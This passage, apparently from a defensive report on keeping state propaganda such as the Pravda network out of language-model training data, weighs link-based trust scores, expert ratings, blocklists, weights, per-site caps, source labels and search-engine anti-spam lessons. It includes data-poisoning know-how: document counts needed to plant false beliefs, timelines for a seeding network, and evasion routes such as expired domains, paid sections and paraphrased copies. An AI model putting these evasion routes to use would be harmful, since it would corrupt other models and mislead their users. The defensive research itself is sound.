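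Gyöngyi and colleagues found the same weakness in a seven-page example. Their expert checked three pages and judged one of them bad. That page still got a trust score of 0.13, above the 0.12 of a good page, because another good page linked to it. The formula uses only the expert's approvals, so a curator has to apply known verdicts against a site separately. Another good page scored zero because no page linked to it.

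They then tested TrustRank on the whole index of the search engine AltaVista, which held 31 million sites in August 2003. To find useful seeds, they ranked sites by how much of the web one could reach from them. Many of the top sites were spam, partly because spammers had copied an entire web directory. They kept only sites listed in major directories, examined 1,250 by hand and chose 178 as seeds. Each seed had to have a clearly identifiable owner, such as a government, a university or a company. TrustRank thus includes a check on honesty about ownership, but it is done by hand and only for the 178 seeds.

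For the test, one of the researchers judged 1,000 other sites. Of these, 748 were usable, and 135 of the usable sites were spam. The five highest trust bands contained virtually no spam, while spam made up half of some PageRank bands. A curator who kept only the ten highest trust bands would have ended up with 86% good sites, but would have lost 45% of the good sites in the sample.

The method could not tell obscure sites apart, which is where a curator would need it most. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no links from other sites, so all of them received zero trust. Gyöngyi and colleagues accepted this because a search engine would show such sites near the bottom of its results anyway. But a training corpus does not rank its documents, so one from an obscure site can count as much as one from a famous site.

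### Whether well-connected sites have better text

Developers would find link scores easier to adopt if central hosts also had better pages. Ostendorff tested whether they do, using 3.01 million documents from 532,628 hosts in a Common Crawl snapshot from early 2024. He scored every document with ten classifiers, six for quality and four for topics such as science or medicine.

He first measured how much a page's score depends on its host. The measure is

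variance between hosts / (variance between hosts + variance within hosts)

which would be 1 if all pages on a host had the same score and 0 if the host made no difference. It came to between 0.43 and 0.62, depending on the classifier, so roughly half of the variation lies between hosts. A sample of three pages was a useful, imperfect guide to the rest of a host (a rank correlation of 0.53, where 1 would be perfect).

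Centrality was a poor way to find good hosts in Ostendorff's simulation of a crawler that could fetch only 10% of the pages. Choosing hosts by harmonic centrality found 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as choosing at random, depending on the classifier used to judge quality. It did worse than random under the widely used classifier from the DataComp-LM project. A crawler given each host's share of good pages in advance would have found 4 to 8 times as many as random choice. Ordering by centrality also nearly halved the number of top-level domains, such as .fr or .org, from 422 to 223.

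Language differences are part of the problem. The DataComp-LM classifier was trained on English text, and it gives the typical non-English host a score of 0.29, compared with 0.0005 for the typical English host. Centrality also varies with language. Its correlation with this classifier's scores is slightly negative across all hosts (−0.083) but slightly positive among English hosts (0.064). Even the strongest correlation among English hosts, 0.237 with a classifier of educational value, is too weak to sort individual hosts.

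"Quality" here means only what the classifiers score, but the result about hosts is also useful for defense. If pages on a host tend to resemble one another, a person can learn something about a site by reading a few of them. Ostendorff warns that three pages may not be enough for every host, and a seeder could hide false stories among ordinary ones.

Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, tested link centrality by training models, which is a better test than comparing one score with another. They gave every document the centrality of its host, then trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens of documents chosen in different ways. Their main measure was betweenness, which counts how often a host lies on the shortest path between two others. Facebook, Google and YouTube score highest, while a small dance-film company and a personal site of creative writing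 are at the low end.

A language model trained on a mixture drawn half from the most central documents and half from the least central averaged 41.4% on 23 benchmark tasks, against 39.8% for one trained on a random sample. Selecting documents with a ranking that approximates PageRank gave 39.6%, slightly worse than random. Filtering with a quality classifier gave 42.3%, and combining the classifier with the half-and-half mixture gave 43.8%. With a smaller model of about 400 million parameters, the mixture gained only 0.1 points.

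These gains are modest, and the details weaken the case for defending a corpus by favoring famous sites. Models trained only on the most central text by betweenness did better than random selection on reasoning but worse on the other four groups of tasks. Among the selections from one end of the ranking, the least central text gave the best results. So the fringe of the web, where a new seeding site would start, also holds text that makes models more capable. The benchmarks don't test whether a model has absorbed propaganda, and a developer who adopted the half-and-half mixture for its scores would give the fringe a great deal of weight.

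### Learning from expert ratings

Experts can judge accuracy directly, but they cover very few sites. The Domain Quality Ratings dataset draws on six sources, including media organisations and professional fact-checkers. These sources rate different qualities, such as reliability, bias and transparency, in different ways, so the dataset combines their ratings into one number between 0 and 1 that captures as much as possible of what the ratings share. It covers 11,520 domains, or about one in ten thousand of those in Common Crawl's latest domain graph.

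In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025) tried to extend such ratings to sites that nobody has rated. They built monthly graphs, each with 45 to 50 million domains and over a billion links, and attached text from the sites' own pages. One model turned each site's text into a list of numbers, and a graph neural network, which learns from a site's neighbors and their neighbors, did the same for its links. To account for time, they averaged these numbers over the last three months of 2024. A small network then predicted the expert ratings of sites whose ratings it had not seen.

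In a separate task, the models classified sites as credible or not credible. The table shows the best result for each kind of evidence in the December 2024 graph. An error of 0.1 means that predictions differed from the expert rating on average by a tenth of the scale.

| Evidence | Average error on expert ratings | Accuracy on credible or not |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same guess for every site) | 0.167 | 53% |
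| A language model's guess from the domain name | 0.162 | 53% |
| Simple statistics about links | 0.145 | 56% |
| Links, with a graph neural network | 0.128 | 69% |
| Text | 0.118 | 73% |
| Text and links | 0.111 | 84% |
| Text and links over three months | 0.107 | 85% |

Kondrup and colleagues report that error fell from 0.162 to 0.107 and accuracy rose from 56% to 85%, but both starting points are weak. The language model, GPT-5-mini, did hardly better than a constant guess, and without web search it declined to rate 19% of the sites. Simple link statistics had already reduced the error to 0.145.

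Text alone cut the error in predicting expert ratings from 0.167 to 0.118, and adding links and time cut it by only another 0.011. This is a little disappointing for a defender, because a seeder writes the text and can change it. Links alone came fairly close, with an error of 0.128, but they were less dependable. Their largest error was 0.76 on a scale of 0 to 1, against about 0.51 for text. When Kondrup and colleagues trained a links-only model on the October graph to classify sites as credible or not, its accuracy fell from 73% in October to 47.5% in November. A model that also used text stayed at 81%.

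This collapse is probably related to how quickly links change. Only 19% of the links in the three monthly graphs appeared in all three. Plain centrality ranks are far steadier. Ostendorff found correlations between 0.85 and 0.92 for host ranks in releases up to about fifteen months apart. An elaborate model captures more of the graph's information than a simple rank does, but needs retraining more often.

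### Phishing is not propaganda

The 85% looks like the most impressive number in the study, and it says the least about seeding campaigns. Its 662,575 labels come from several sources of very different sizes. About 98% come from four collections of phishing sites, which imitate banks or shops to steal passwords, together with legitimate sites for comparison. Another source lists some 31,500 sites that spread malware. Lists of misinformation sites supply only 4,818 labels, or 0.7%, and lists of sources that Wikipedia editors have judged supply 3,935. (The groups overlap a little.)

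Phishing sites and Pravda sites both hide who runs them, but they have little else in common. A phishing site often disappears quickly and needs only one convincing page, while Pravda's sites publish in bulk every day. A model trained on phishing sites may learn to recognise websites that look disposable, which include many honest sites that are new or neglected.

Kondrup and colleagues trained a model only on the misinformation labels and tested it on all the test sites. It got 47.1% right, which is worse than giving every site the same label. Since nearly all the test sites came from the phishing collections, this shows that learning about misinformation did not help with phishing. They did not run the reverse test, training on phishing and testing only on misinformation sites. A curator would need that result before using the classifier against propaganda.

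The expert ratings are better evidence, since they concern news sites and the raters cared about reliability. But experts rate sites that somebody has already noticed. A seeding network in its first months has no ratings, so the model would have to recognise it from its resemblance to known unreliable sites. The test does not quite measure this ability, because Kondrup and colleagues split the rated sites by score and otherwise at random. Sites with the same owner could therefore appear in both the training and test sets, and recognising a sister of a training site is easier than recognising a new operator's site.

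### What reputation can show about a campaign

These studies tested search spam, classifier scores, benchmark results, news ratings and phishing. None of them scored the sites of a known seeding campaign, so the claims below about campaigns are inferences.

Trust scores should work best against a new network whose sites link mainly to one another. However many sites the network has, TrustRank scores them all zero until one gets a link from a trusted site or from a site that has received trust through links. Millions of honest sites also score zero because they have no such link. A zero score is therefore a fair reason to limit an unknown source's influence, but it is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

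A fake outlet's score of zero may not last once its campaign becomes known. Journalists and researchers who expose the outlet sometimes link to it, and a link formula counts a warning the same way as a recommendation. A curator can correct this for outlets that are already notorious, so the error is most dangerous when a few people have noticed a site but no rater has assessed it.

Link scores are almost useless against RT or a Chinese state broadcaster because many sites link to them. Experts can rate these outlets low for inaccuracy, but a low rating doesn't settle whether a developer should remove what a state says openly in its own name.

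Comments on other people's pages, like those in Graf and colleagues' simulation, get past all these scores because a host's score applies to everything on it, including comments. Gyöngyi and colleagues left 22 hosts of personal web pages out of their test for a similar reason: so many people wrote on each that neither "good" nor "bad" fitted. Facebook, the most central host in Badoni and colleagues' ranking, is the extreme case. For such sites, a curator needs evidence about the author or the individual page.

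Centrality ranks usually move slowly, so a host that climbs quickly is worth checking. An honest site may also climb after a big story, so a curator can use a jump only to choose which hosts to review first. Seeders can watch the same scores, because Common Crawl offers harmonic centrality and PageRank as a free download. *Built two free SEO tools on CC Web Graph data* describes search-optimisation tools that already use the scores of 120 million domains.

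A direct test would be fairly easy because Common Crawl has link graphs from before and after February 2024, when VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network. Researchers could compute trust scores for the network's sites in each graph and compare them with those of equally new, honest news sites in the same languages. This would show whether the network stood out before anyone had named it, and how many honest sites would also have been flagged by a threshold that caught the network. Badoni and colleagues scored an entire host graph in fewer than nine GPU-hours, so the test should need little computing.

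## Using a source's identity to drop, limit or label its text

A curator who has a score for every site still has to decide whether to block, downweight, cap or label the low-scoring ones. These actions differ most in how well they work against a seeder who responds by publishing more.

### Blocklists

Dolma 3's blocklist targets spam and adult sites, and TildeOpen's targets sanctioned outlets, so neither shows how a developer would block a site only because it has a bad reputation.

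A blocklist works only on addresses that somebody has already identified, and it does not affect copies of the same text on other sites. This matters for Pravda because most of the German edition's material came from Telegram channels that anyone else can copy.

Dolma 3 applies the blocklist before deduplication, which is the safer order. If deduplication ran first, it might keep Pravda's copy of an article that an honest site had also published, and blocking Pravda would then delete the only copy left.

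### Weights

Downweighting suits a site with a poor score and no proven deception. Suppose a campaign needs k documents in the final corpus, and the curator samples its sites at weight w. The campaign then has to place

k / w

documents that would otherwise have been included. A weight of 0.1 raises the required volume tenfold but sets no upper limit.

How much this hurts depends on k. For beliefs, *Believe It or Not* (2025) is a better guide than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor. The study planted false facts in language models by training them further on synthetic documents. The facts typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each to take hold, and implausible facts needed more.

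Suppose the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in a year, nearly 10,000 a day, all repeating one false claim. If every page were crawled and 1.2% survived the pipeline, the average for Dolma 3, the network would need 17 to 84 days to get 2,000 to 10,000 documents into the training data. If each document had a weight of 0.1, reaching the same effective number would take between 170 days and 2.3 years. These assumptions are crude, and planting a fact in a finished model is probably easier than planting it during pretraining. But the tenfold delay could still matter because it would give a developer more time to notice the network.

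Quality sampling can cancel most of the penalty on a low-weighted site. If a curator multiplies the site's weight by the quality weight, and the quality curve includes the best pages seven times, as one of Dolma 3's does, a fluent page from a site at weight 0.1 still counts as 0.7 of a page. To keep the penalty, the curator should apply the site's weight after the quality weight and forbid upsampling for low-scoring sites.

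A weighting scheme also needs a rule for sites that have no score. Badoni and colleagues discarded about 5% of their documents because the hosts were missing from the web graph. That is reasonable in an experiment, but in a real corpus it would exclude obscure sites entirely.

### Caps

A cap of 1,000 documents per site limits a campaign of 150 sites to 150,000 documents, but one spread over 10,000 sites can still contribute up to 10 million. The table shows how many pages each option leaves for the other filters when a campaign publishes 3.6 million pages and when it publishes ten times as many.

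| Action | 150 sites, 3.6 million pages | 10,000 sites, 3.6 million pages | 150 sites, 36 million pages | 10,000 sites, 36 million pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 million | 3.6 million | 36 million | 36 million |
| Weight of 0.1 | 360,000 | 360,000 | 3.6 million | 3.6 million |
| Cap of 1,000 per site | 150,000 | 3.6 million | 150,000 | 10 million |
| Cap, then weight of 0.1 | 15,000 | 360,000 | 15,000 | 1 million |

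The cap works very well against 150 sites, and the seeder gains nothing by publishing more. It has no effect on 10,000 sites with 360 pages each, because no site reaches the limit.

Even on the smaller network, the cap works only if it is applied before the other filters. Each of the 150 sites publishes 24,000 pages, of which about 290 would survive filtering at the average rate, so a cap of 1,000 pages per site on the finished corpus would remove none of them.

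A sensible per-site cap also cannot hold a campaign below a small number of documents. To keep 150 sites under a total of 2,000 documents, the curator would have to cap each site at 13. Caps are better at stopping a campaign from dominating a topic than at keeping its message out of the training data.

Capping how much text a corpus takes from each host also discards text from large honest sites. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig et al., 2025) reports that about 0.2% of hosts in the DataComp-LM corpus had more than roughly 1,000 documents each, and together they held 41.6% of the data. Another 1.8% had between 100 and 1,000 each and held 23.5%.

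By these figures, a cap of 1,000 documents per host would delete between 15% and 39% of the corpus, if shares of data and of documents are about equal. The 1.8% of hosts with 100 to 1,000 documents each hold 23.5% of all documents, so the average host has between about 8 and 77. The largest 0.2% of hosts now contribute between 3 and 32 documents to that average, and the cap would reduce their contribution to 2 (0.2% × 1,000). That is far too much data to lose for the sake of defense, so a curator would need to exempt large sites that somebody has vetted.

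The curator must also decide what counts as one site. A cap per host is easy to dodge because new host names are free, while a cap per domain makes thousands of unrelated bloggers on one hosting platform share the same cap. The natural unit is the operator, but the curator must first work out which sites belong to each one.

### Labelling the source

Gao and colleagues tested a simple form of source labelling called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's host name (Wikipedia's, for example) in front of its text. The model read the label but was not trained to predict it. For the last 10%, they removed the labels, because users don't normally type a source before a question.

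The main MeCo model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. It averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for a model trained normally on the same text. Normal training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so labelling saved a third of the data. Without the final unlabelled stage, the average fell to 50.3%. MeCo also helped at three other model sizes and with two other corpora.

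The labels still affected the model after training. When Gao and colleagues put the host name of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, before commonsense questions, the model answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 60.9% with the name of a trivia site and 54.7% with no name. The model had evidently linked sources to kinds of text, but the higher quiz score doesn't show that it treated a trivia site's claims as more likely to be true.

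Replacing each host name with a random string worked just as well on the benchmarks, so the gain seems to come from telling the model which documents belong together, not from the names themselves. Invented host names that sounded suitable also raised benchmark scores, which suggests that a seeder could gain some credibility by choosing a respectable name. Random strings would remove that advantage, and a curator who had identified a network could assign the same string to all its hosts. Gao and colleagues tested neither defense.

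MeCo's unlabelled final stage is a drawback for a defender because, in Tice and colleagues' experiment, text about AI had its strongest effect at that point in training.

The evidence for MeCo is also limited because Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once, used only English text, and did not study how instruction tuning changes the labels' effect. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that, in experiments with artificial languages generated by formal grammars, models trained with labels were worse at working out the kind of text from a short prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer.

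### Do models learn whom to distrust?

MeCo shows that models use source labels, but a defender needs models to discount claims from unreliable sources. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge information from different sources, notes that pretraining text comes without a record of its origin, so models must tell sources apart mostly by style. It suggests training with source labels as a possible remedy but does not test it.

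Names and credentials inside a text don't seem to have much effect on whether a model absorbs its claims. *Believe It or Not* compared versions of its false documents that attributed the claims to famous people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The models absorbed the false facts about equally well in all three cases. Consistency between documents and direct repetition of the claim mattered far more, and a seeding campaign can easily supply both.

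Fine-tuning experiments in which a source had a track record gave more encouraging results. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements of the form "this alias means Cleopatra", together with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random tags, one used only for statements that agreed with the answers and the other only for statements that did not.

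In a second stage, the model was trained on new statements, each with one of the two tags, and had no answers to check them against. It learned the ones with the reliable tag better, although nothing in that stage rewarded it for doing so. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it grew with model size. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model. Two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots, and the model learned to recall the descriptions from the outlet that had been right more often. Early tests of whether it would also act on those descriptions were inconclusive.

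Three details from Krasheninnikov and colleagues are less comforting:

- On direct questions about who an alias referred to, the model absorbed statements with a tag it had never seen even better than those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, and the result changed when they trained on everything in one stage. If it held in pretraining, a seeder's brand-new site would start with more credibility than a site with a good record.
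- When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed its false statements more than the unreliable tag's true ones. A source that is usually accurate can therefore pass on its occasional lies.
- A reliable source, for the model, is one that agrees with the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could make a bad source look good, and a campaign with many sites could try to create the same agreement on purpose.

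Neither fine-tuning study tested deliberate deception, such as a publisher who builds a record of accuracy to exploit it later. Both used artificial data and sources with fixed error rates. MeCo did not study dishonest sources separately. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), on AI agents that store notes for later use, has the same gap. It tested ranking those notes by trust labels, but it assumes that the labels are correct and that an attacker cannot get a better one.

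A developer could label a source's text with its reliability, for example "this source is often wrong". Models should find such a label easiest to use when it is in the prompt, but tests there have had mixed results. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when facts conflicted, models clearly favored sources with a better reputation. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two open models, Gemma and Qwen, answered multiple-choice questions after reading advice from a predictor whose accuracy the prompt stated. Their answers moved toward the advice even when the stated accuracy was 0%, which should have moved them away from it. Models may use a warning even less well when they see it once in training.

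For now, labels are a cheap addition to blocking and capping, and the evidence doesn't support relying on them instead.

### Several authors on one page

All four actions treat a site as if it had one author, but a newspaper's page may hold a staff article about a hospital, a sponsored article paid for by a clinic, and forty comments from readers. Seeders gain more from commenting on a newspaper's site when the newspaper has a better reputation.

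Text extraction usually removes the page code that separates an article from its comments. When Graf and colleagues posted a comment to a test site on their own machine, the extracted text had the commenter's user name on one line and the comment below it, with nothing to mark it as a comment. A curator who wants to record who wrote each passage therefore has to do so before extraction.

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the pipeline, none of which they test.

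**Handling comments separately.** The extraction software could strip comments out, or keep them and filter them more strictly, for example by quality or age. This looks practical because the blogging software WordPress accounts for 85% of the pages counted as having comments, so a few extraction rules might cover most cases. Stripping all comments would remove the content of forums and question-and-answer sites.

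**Flagging pages open to anonymous posting.** The curator could downweight or flag any page that lets people comment without an account. Graf and colleagues describe such pages as a significant fraction of the crawlable web, but by their own counts the share is roughly 0.8% (3.4% of pages have comments, and about 23% of those allow anonymous posting). The measure would therefore affect few pages, though it would penalize a blogger's articles for the blog's comment settings. Applying the lower weight only to the comments would be fairer, but it requires the separate handling just described. The flag also misses seeders who register accounts.

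Common Crawl often captures the same page more than once, so a curator can see which user-written text appeared between two crawls and treat it as riskier. A burst of new comments on a ten-year-old recipe looks odd, but popular pages also gain honest comments all the time. The method doesn't work on pages captured only once, and a comment posted before the first capture would look like part of the original page.

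Website owners can also help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, or moderating repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues expect this to lower the share of pages that an attacker can write on. Developers can't make owners do this, and abandoned blogs have nobody to change their settings.

Sponsored articles are harder to filter out than comments because the publisher places them in the main text. Some carry a notice such as "paid content", which a curator could look for before text extraction removes it. If the publisher hides the payment, the article looks the same as staff writing, and its resemblance to articles elsewhere might be the only clue.

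## What search engines learned from fighting web spam

Search companies have dealt with disguised sponsored articles, and with most other ways of faking a good reputation, for far longer than language-model developers have. Repeatedly, engineers have rewarded some feature of web pages, publishers have learned to manufacture it, and the engineers have changed what they reward. Curators who start to weight websites by reputation should expect the same cycle.

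### From keywords to borrowed reputations

Early search engines ranked a page largely by how well its words matched the query, so publishers packed their pages with likely search words. Google still forbids this practice, called keyword stuffing, and gives the example of a block of text listing every city the publisher wants the page to rank for. Curators can filter out such pages easily, since Dolma 3's rules drop documents that repeat themselves. But most pipelines still depend on a page's own words, and Ostendorff names only domain blocklists and starting lists of sites drawn from social media as exceptions in production. Propaganda written like a helpful explanation can get a high score from a quality classifier, much as keyword stuffing got pages high rankings in early search engines.

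Search engineers turned to links to rank pages because a publisher doesn't control what other people link to. Some publishers responded with link farms, groups of sites that exist only to link to a target, like the twenty hosts in the small web described earlier. Others bought links. Google's policies now forbid paying for links, trading products for them, and leaving forum comments signed with promotional links.

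One fix was to let trust spread only from vetted sites, as TrustRank does. Another was to combine evidence from links and text, so that a seeder has to fake both. According to Ostendorff, Castillo and colleagues showed in 2007 that features of the link graph classify web spam better than content alone. Links don't always beat text, though, as Kondrup and colleagues found when predicting news ratings.

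Google also asks website owners to mark paid links in the page's code so that the links pass on no ranking credit. The same marking lets a journalist link to a fake outlet without recommending it. A curator who computes link scores could leave out marked links if the link graph records the marking.

Content farms publish masses of cheap articles, each written to match a popular search. In March 2024, Google overhauled its rule against "spammy auto-generated content" and renamed it "scaled content abuse", as Search Engine Journal describes. Google announced the change in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), along with policies on expired domains and site reputation. The new rule prohibits making many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, with little value for readers, whether a person or a machine wrote them. This is a better test now that language models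 can write passable articles and honest writers use them too.

The Pravda network closely fits Google's examples of scaled content, which include scraping and translating feeds, stitching together text from other sites, and creating several sites to hide the scale of the operation. Google's definition of spam now also covers attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its search results, a change that Search Engine Roundtable's *June 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) lists among the previous month's news. Because this change concerns live search, a network that targeted only training data would not technically break the rule, though its pages would look much the same to a reviewer.

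An expired domain is a web address whose owner has stopped paying for it. According to Practical Ecommerce, such a domain often keeps the standing it earned through links, so some search optimisers buy it and publish something new there. Google's examples of this practice are casino pages on a former elementary school's site and medical products on a former charity's. Practical Ecommerce calls these examples extreme and thinks Google may later act against more common uses.

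A reputation score for training data would have the same weakness, because centrality ranks change slowly and a domain's buyer would keep its good rank for a long time. Common Crawl keeps old captures, so curators can compare what a site published before and after a sudden change, and they should score the two periods separately. A corpus built from many years of crawls may contain both the school's old pages and the casino's new ones, and a host-level blocklist would delete the school's pages too.

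Publishers can also use a site's reputation without buying its domain. In what the search industry calls parasite SEO (search engine optimisation), a third party places its pages on a trusted site so that they rank higher than they would elsewhere. Google's example in *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* is a set of payday-loan reviews on an educational website. Google gave site owners two months to make changes before it began enforcing its site reputation policy on 5 May 2024.

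It was difficult to decide how closely a host had to supervise the third party. In September 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Web Search Spam Policies*, Google defined close involvement as the host directly producing unique content, for example through its own staff or freelancers working for that staff. Google updated the policy again that November and explained in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that its systems may also treat part of a site as a separate site, which means that part can lose traffic without having broken any rule.

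### The publishers' complaint

Many newspapers earn money from sponsored sections, coupon pages and affiliate reviews, which are reviews that earn a commission when a reader buys something. Under the site reputation policy, a Google reviewer could judge such a section to be spam and apply a manual action, a penalty that lowers it in the search results. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that publishers complained the policy penalized the wrong people and could remove an ordinary source of income from search almost overnight.

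Google began enforcing the policy in Europe in January 2025, and the German media company ActMeraki complained to the European Commission that April. On 13 November the Commission opened an inquiry under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. It wanted to know whether Google treats publishers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, according to CDE Almería's *EU investigates Google for possible DMA breach in demoting media content*. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the Commission's view that the policy affects a "common and legitimate" way for publishers to earn money. A company that breaches the Act can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

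Google called the inquiry "misguided", The Current reports, but it offered changes in May 2026. On 28 August, it announced in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that from 30 August these manual actions would no longer affect search results in the European Economic Area (the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). For searches there, Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. The penalty still applies to searches from elsewhere.

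Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed the change and said that the old policy "unfairly penalised publishers", according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*. He also said that the Commission would monitor how Google applies the new policy. His statement did not close the case, and SMARTmania's *Google tvrdí, že kvůli požadavkům Bruselu musí z hledání odstranit ceny hotelů*, a Czech report from the autumn, still describes the dispute as open. The Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 in separate cases about Google favoring its own services and restricting app developers.

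It is unclear how many honest sections Google demoted. The Commission said its monitoring had found "indications" that Google was demoting news sites, the publishers had money at stake, and Google changed course before anyone ruled. Still, a well-staffed company with human reviewers, written rules and an appeals process ended up in a dispute over whether ordinary newspaper business was spam. A curator who filters millions of sites automatically should expect to make more mistakes than Google.

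### How a training corpus differs from a search engine

A search company can correct its results at any time. When Google changed its policy, it promised to lift every earlier manual action of this type for European searchers. A developer who discovers that a filter dropped good newspapers can restore them in the next corpus, but the finished model was still trained without them.

Curators of training data also have more time than search engines. Google must rank a new site almost immediately, while a curator working with years of crawls can use what investigators have learned since the pages were collected. Once VIGINUM had exposed Pravda, a curator could remove the network's pages from every earlier crawl. Curators could also hold back text from unknown sites for a year in case investigators find a problem, though their models would then be trained on less text about recent events that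 only small publishers cover.

A search company also knows what people search for, which results they see and which they click. This data would be useful, if imperfect, evidence against little-read sites like Pravda's. Curators working from a crawl don't have it, but some may be able to get it because in July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to share anonymised data on queries, clicks, views and rankings with rivals, including AI services that offer web search. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) describes the order and Google's appeal against it. The licence terms would determine whether a developer could use this data to choose training text.

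When Google applies a manual action, it notifies the site's owner, who can ask for reconsideration and in some cases go on to mediation. The notices can be slow. Google took about two months to email affected sites about the European change, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Email Notifications For Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions No Longer Impact* (2026). None of the curation pipelines described so far notifies publishers or lets them appeal. Publishers would not complain unprompted either, because they would notice losing visitors but have no reason to notice that a corpus excludes them.

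Curators therefore have to look for their own mistakes, and they can do this quite cheaply. Suppose that reviewers read a random sample of 300 sites that a filter removed and find no honest ones. If 1% of the removed sites were honest, the chance of missing all of them would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

so the true share is probably below 1%. The sample has to come from each language separately, or a filter that is accurate in English could hide a bad error rate in Latvian.

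In its 2024 post, Google tells owners of penalised pages that moving them to a new domain without a reputation is far less likely to cause trouble. This makes sense for a search engine, which ranks pages against one another, because the moved pages lose the advantage they got from the old domain's reputation. A training corpus doesn't rank its pages, so if it has no reputation weights either, the move would change nothing.

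Google's site reputation policy exempts wire services, press-release sites and newspapers that carry each other's stories. A reader who finds the same press release on five websites is barely harmed, but a model trained on all five copies may memorize it, as Llama did with a Chinese broadcaster's release. Curators should therefore deduplicate repeated text even when its publishers are reputable.

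Curators can discard far more pages than a search company can. Someone who can't find a particular shop will blame the search engine. The final Dolma 3 mix includes only about a third of the documents that survived deduplication, so a filter that wrongly removed one in ten would still leave nearly three times as many as the mix needs. Ostendorff estimates that each Common Crawl snapshot he examined missed tens of millions of high-quality pages whose addresses the crawler already knew, a loss that nobody who trains on the corpus sees.

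Curators can discard only a limited amount of text. The best documents are scarce enough that Dolma 3 repeats some of them, so losing those would make the training data worse. Curators also have much less text to spare in small languages.

Finally, seeders learn about their results much more slowly than spammers do. Someone trying to climb Google's rankings can check them every day, and Google's policies forbid automated programs that do so. Seeders can check whether Common Crawl captured their pages, but they must wait for the next model to find out whether the pages had any effect. Dolma 3's crawls, for example, end in December 2024, and the Allen Institute documented the resulting models in 2025. Even then, seeders would struggle to tell whether a model's answers were influenced by their pages in the training data or by live search. A filter for training data may therefore stay useful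 for longer than a ranking rule, especially if its details are not public, though curators wait as long as seeders do to learn whether it worked.

### Lessons that carry over

Publishers abused each signal after search companies began to reward it, and the same would probably happen with training data. Today's pipelines give an article hardly any extra weight for appearing in a famous newspaper, apart from Common Crawl's tendency to crawl well-connected hosts more deeply. Seeders therefore have little reason to pay for space there to influence training data. If developers start weighting text by its host's reputation, that space will become valuable to seeders, and some publishers will sell it. Curators should plan for this before introducing the weights.

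The best protection is to score parts of a site separately. Google assumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its domain, unless a reviewer finds the page's section out of place. Ostendorff makes a similar assumption in his proposed crawler, which samples three pages from each host and then fully crawls the most promising hosts. In his simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth. The method works for finding good text in general, but it fails on a newspaper that rents out one section, so a defender would need to sample each section.

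Google's European arrangement also suggests a milder response to a suspicious section than deleting it. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, calls the separation of a section "a withdrawal of a subsidy" rather than an intervention against a ranking. A curator could likewise give a suspicious section the weight of an unknown site. An honest coupon page suspected by mistake would then count for less but stay in the data, while a seeder who had paid for a newspaper's name would gain nothing from it. Text that would do harm even at an unknown site's weight needs a cap or a block instead.

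Google's revised policy also shows how to handle a publisher's aim, which neither a reviewer nor a curator can observe. The rule still turns on whether somebody placed content on a site mainly to exploit its ranking. To decide this, Google has its reviewers look at evidence of how much control the host has over the pages. It lists four main factors and says that none is necessary or sufficient by itself. Curators can use some of them:

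| What Google's reviewers consider | What a curator can see |
|---|---|
| Whether the section looks like the rest of the site | Only the raw page code shows this, because text extraction discards the layout |
| Whether its quality is lower than the rest of the site's | Classifier scores for the two parts, which are a rough guide |
| Whether someone clearly takes responsibility for it | Names and notices, if text extraction keeps them |
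| Whether the same text appears on many other sites | Deduplication records, which cover the whole corpus |

Google illustrates the factors with three cases. Its reviewers would probably accept a newspaper's coupon section that the paper helps edit and that readers can reach from the home page, and a freelancer's interviews with celebrity chefs, even if the freelancer sells similar work elsewhere. They would probably act against an unsigned article promoting cannabis oils on a business site when the site's menus don't link to the article and its text is copied from a marketplace.

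These tests work less well when a clinic buys an article in a newspaper. If the paper prints the article in its usual style, names an editor and labels it as paid, Google has little reason to object, because readers know the article is paid. For training, it matters more whether text extraction keeps the notice of payment than whether the article matches the site's design.

The cannabis article is easy to catch because it is a copy. If a seeder used a language model to publish the same claim on a hundred sites, worded differently on each, neither Google's fourth factor nor a curator's deduplication records would catch it.

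## Finding the same story retold across many pages

A curator has to match pages by meaning as well as by wording to catch a claim that a hundred sites each word differently. This is hard to do safely because honest pages also often repeat one another.

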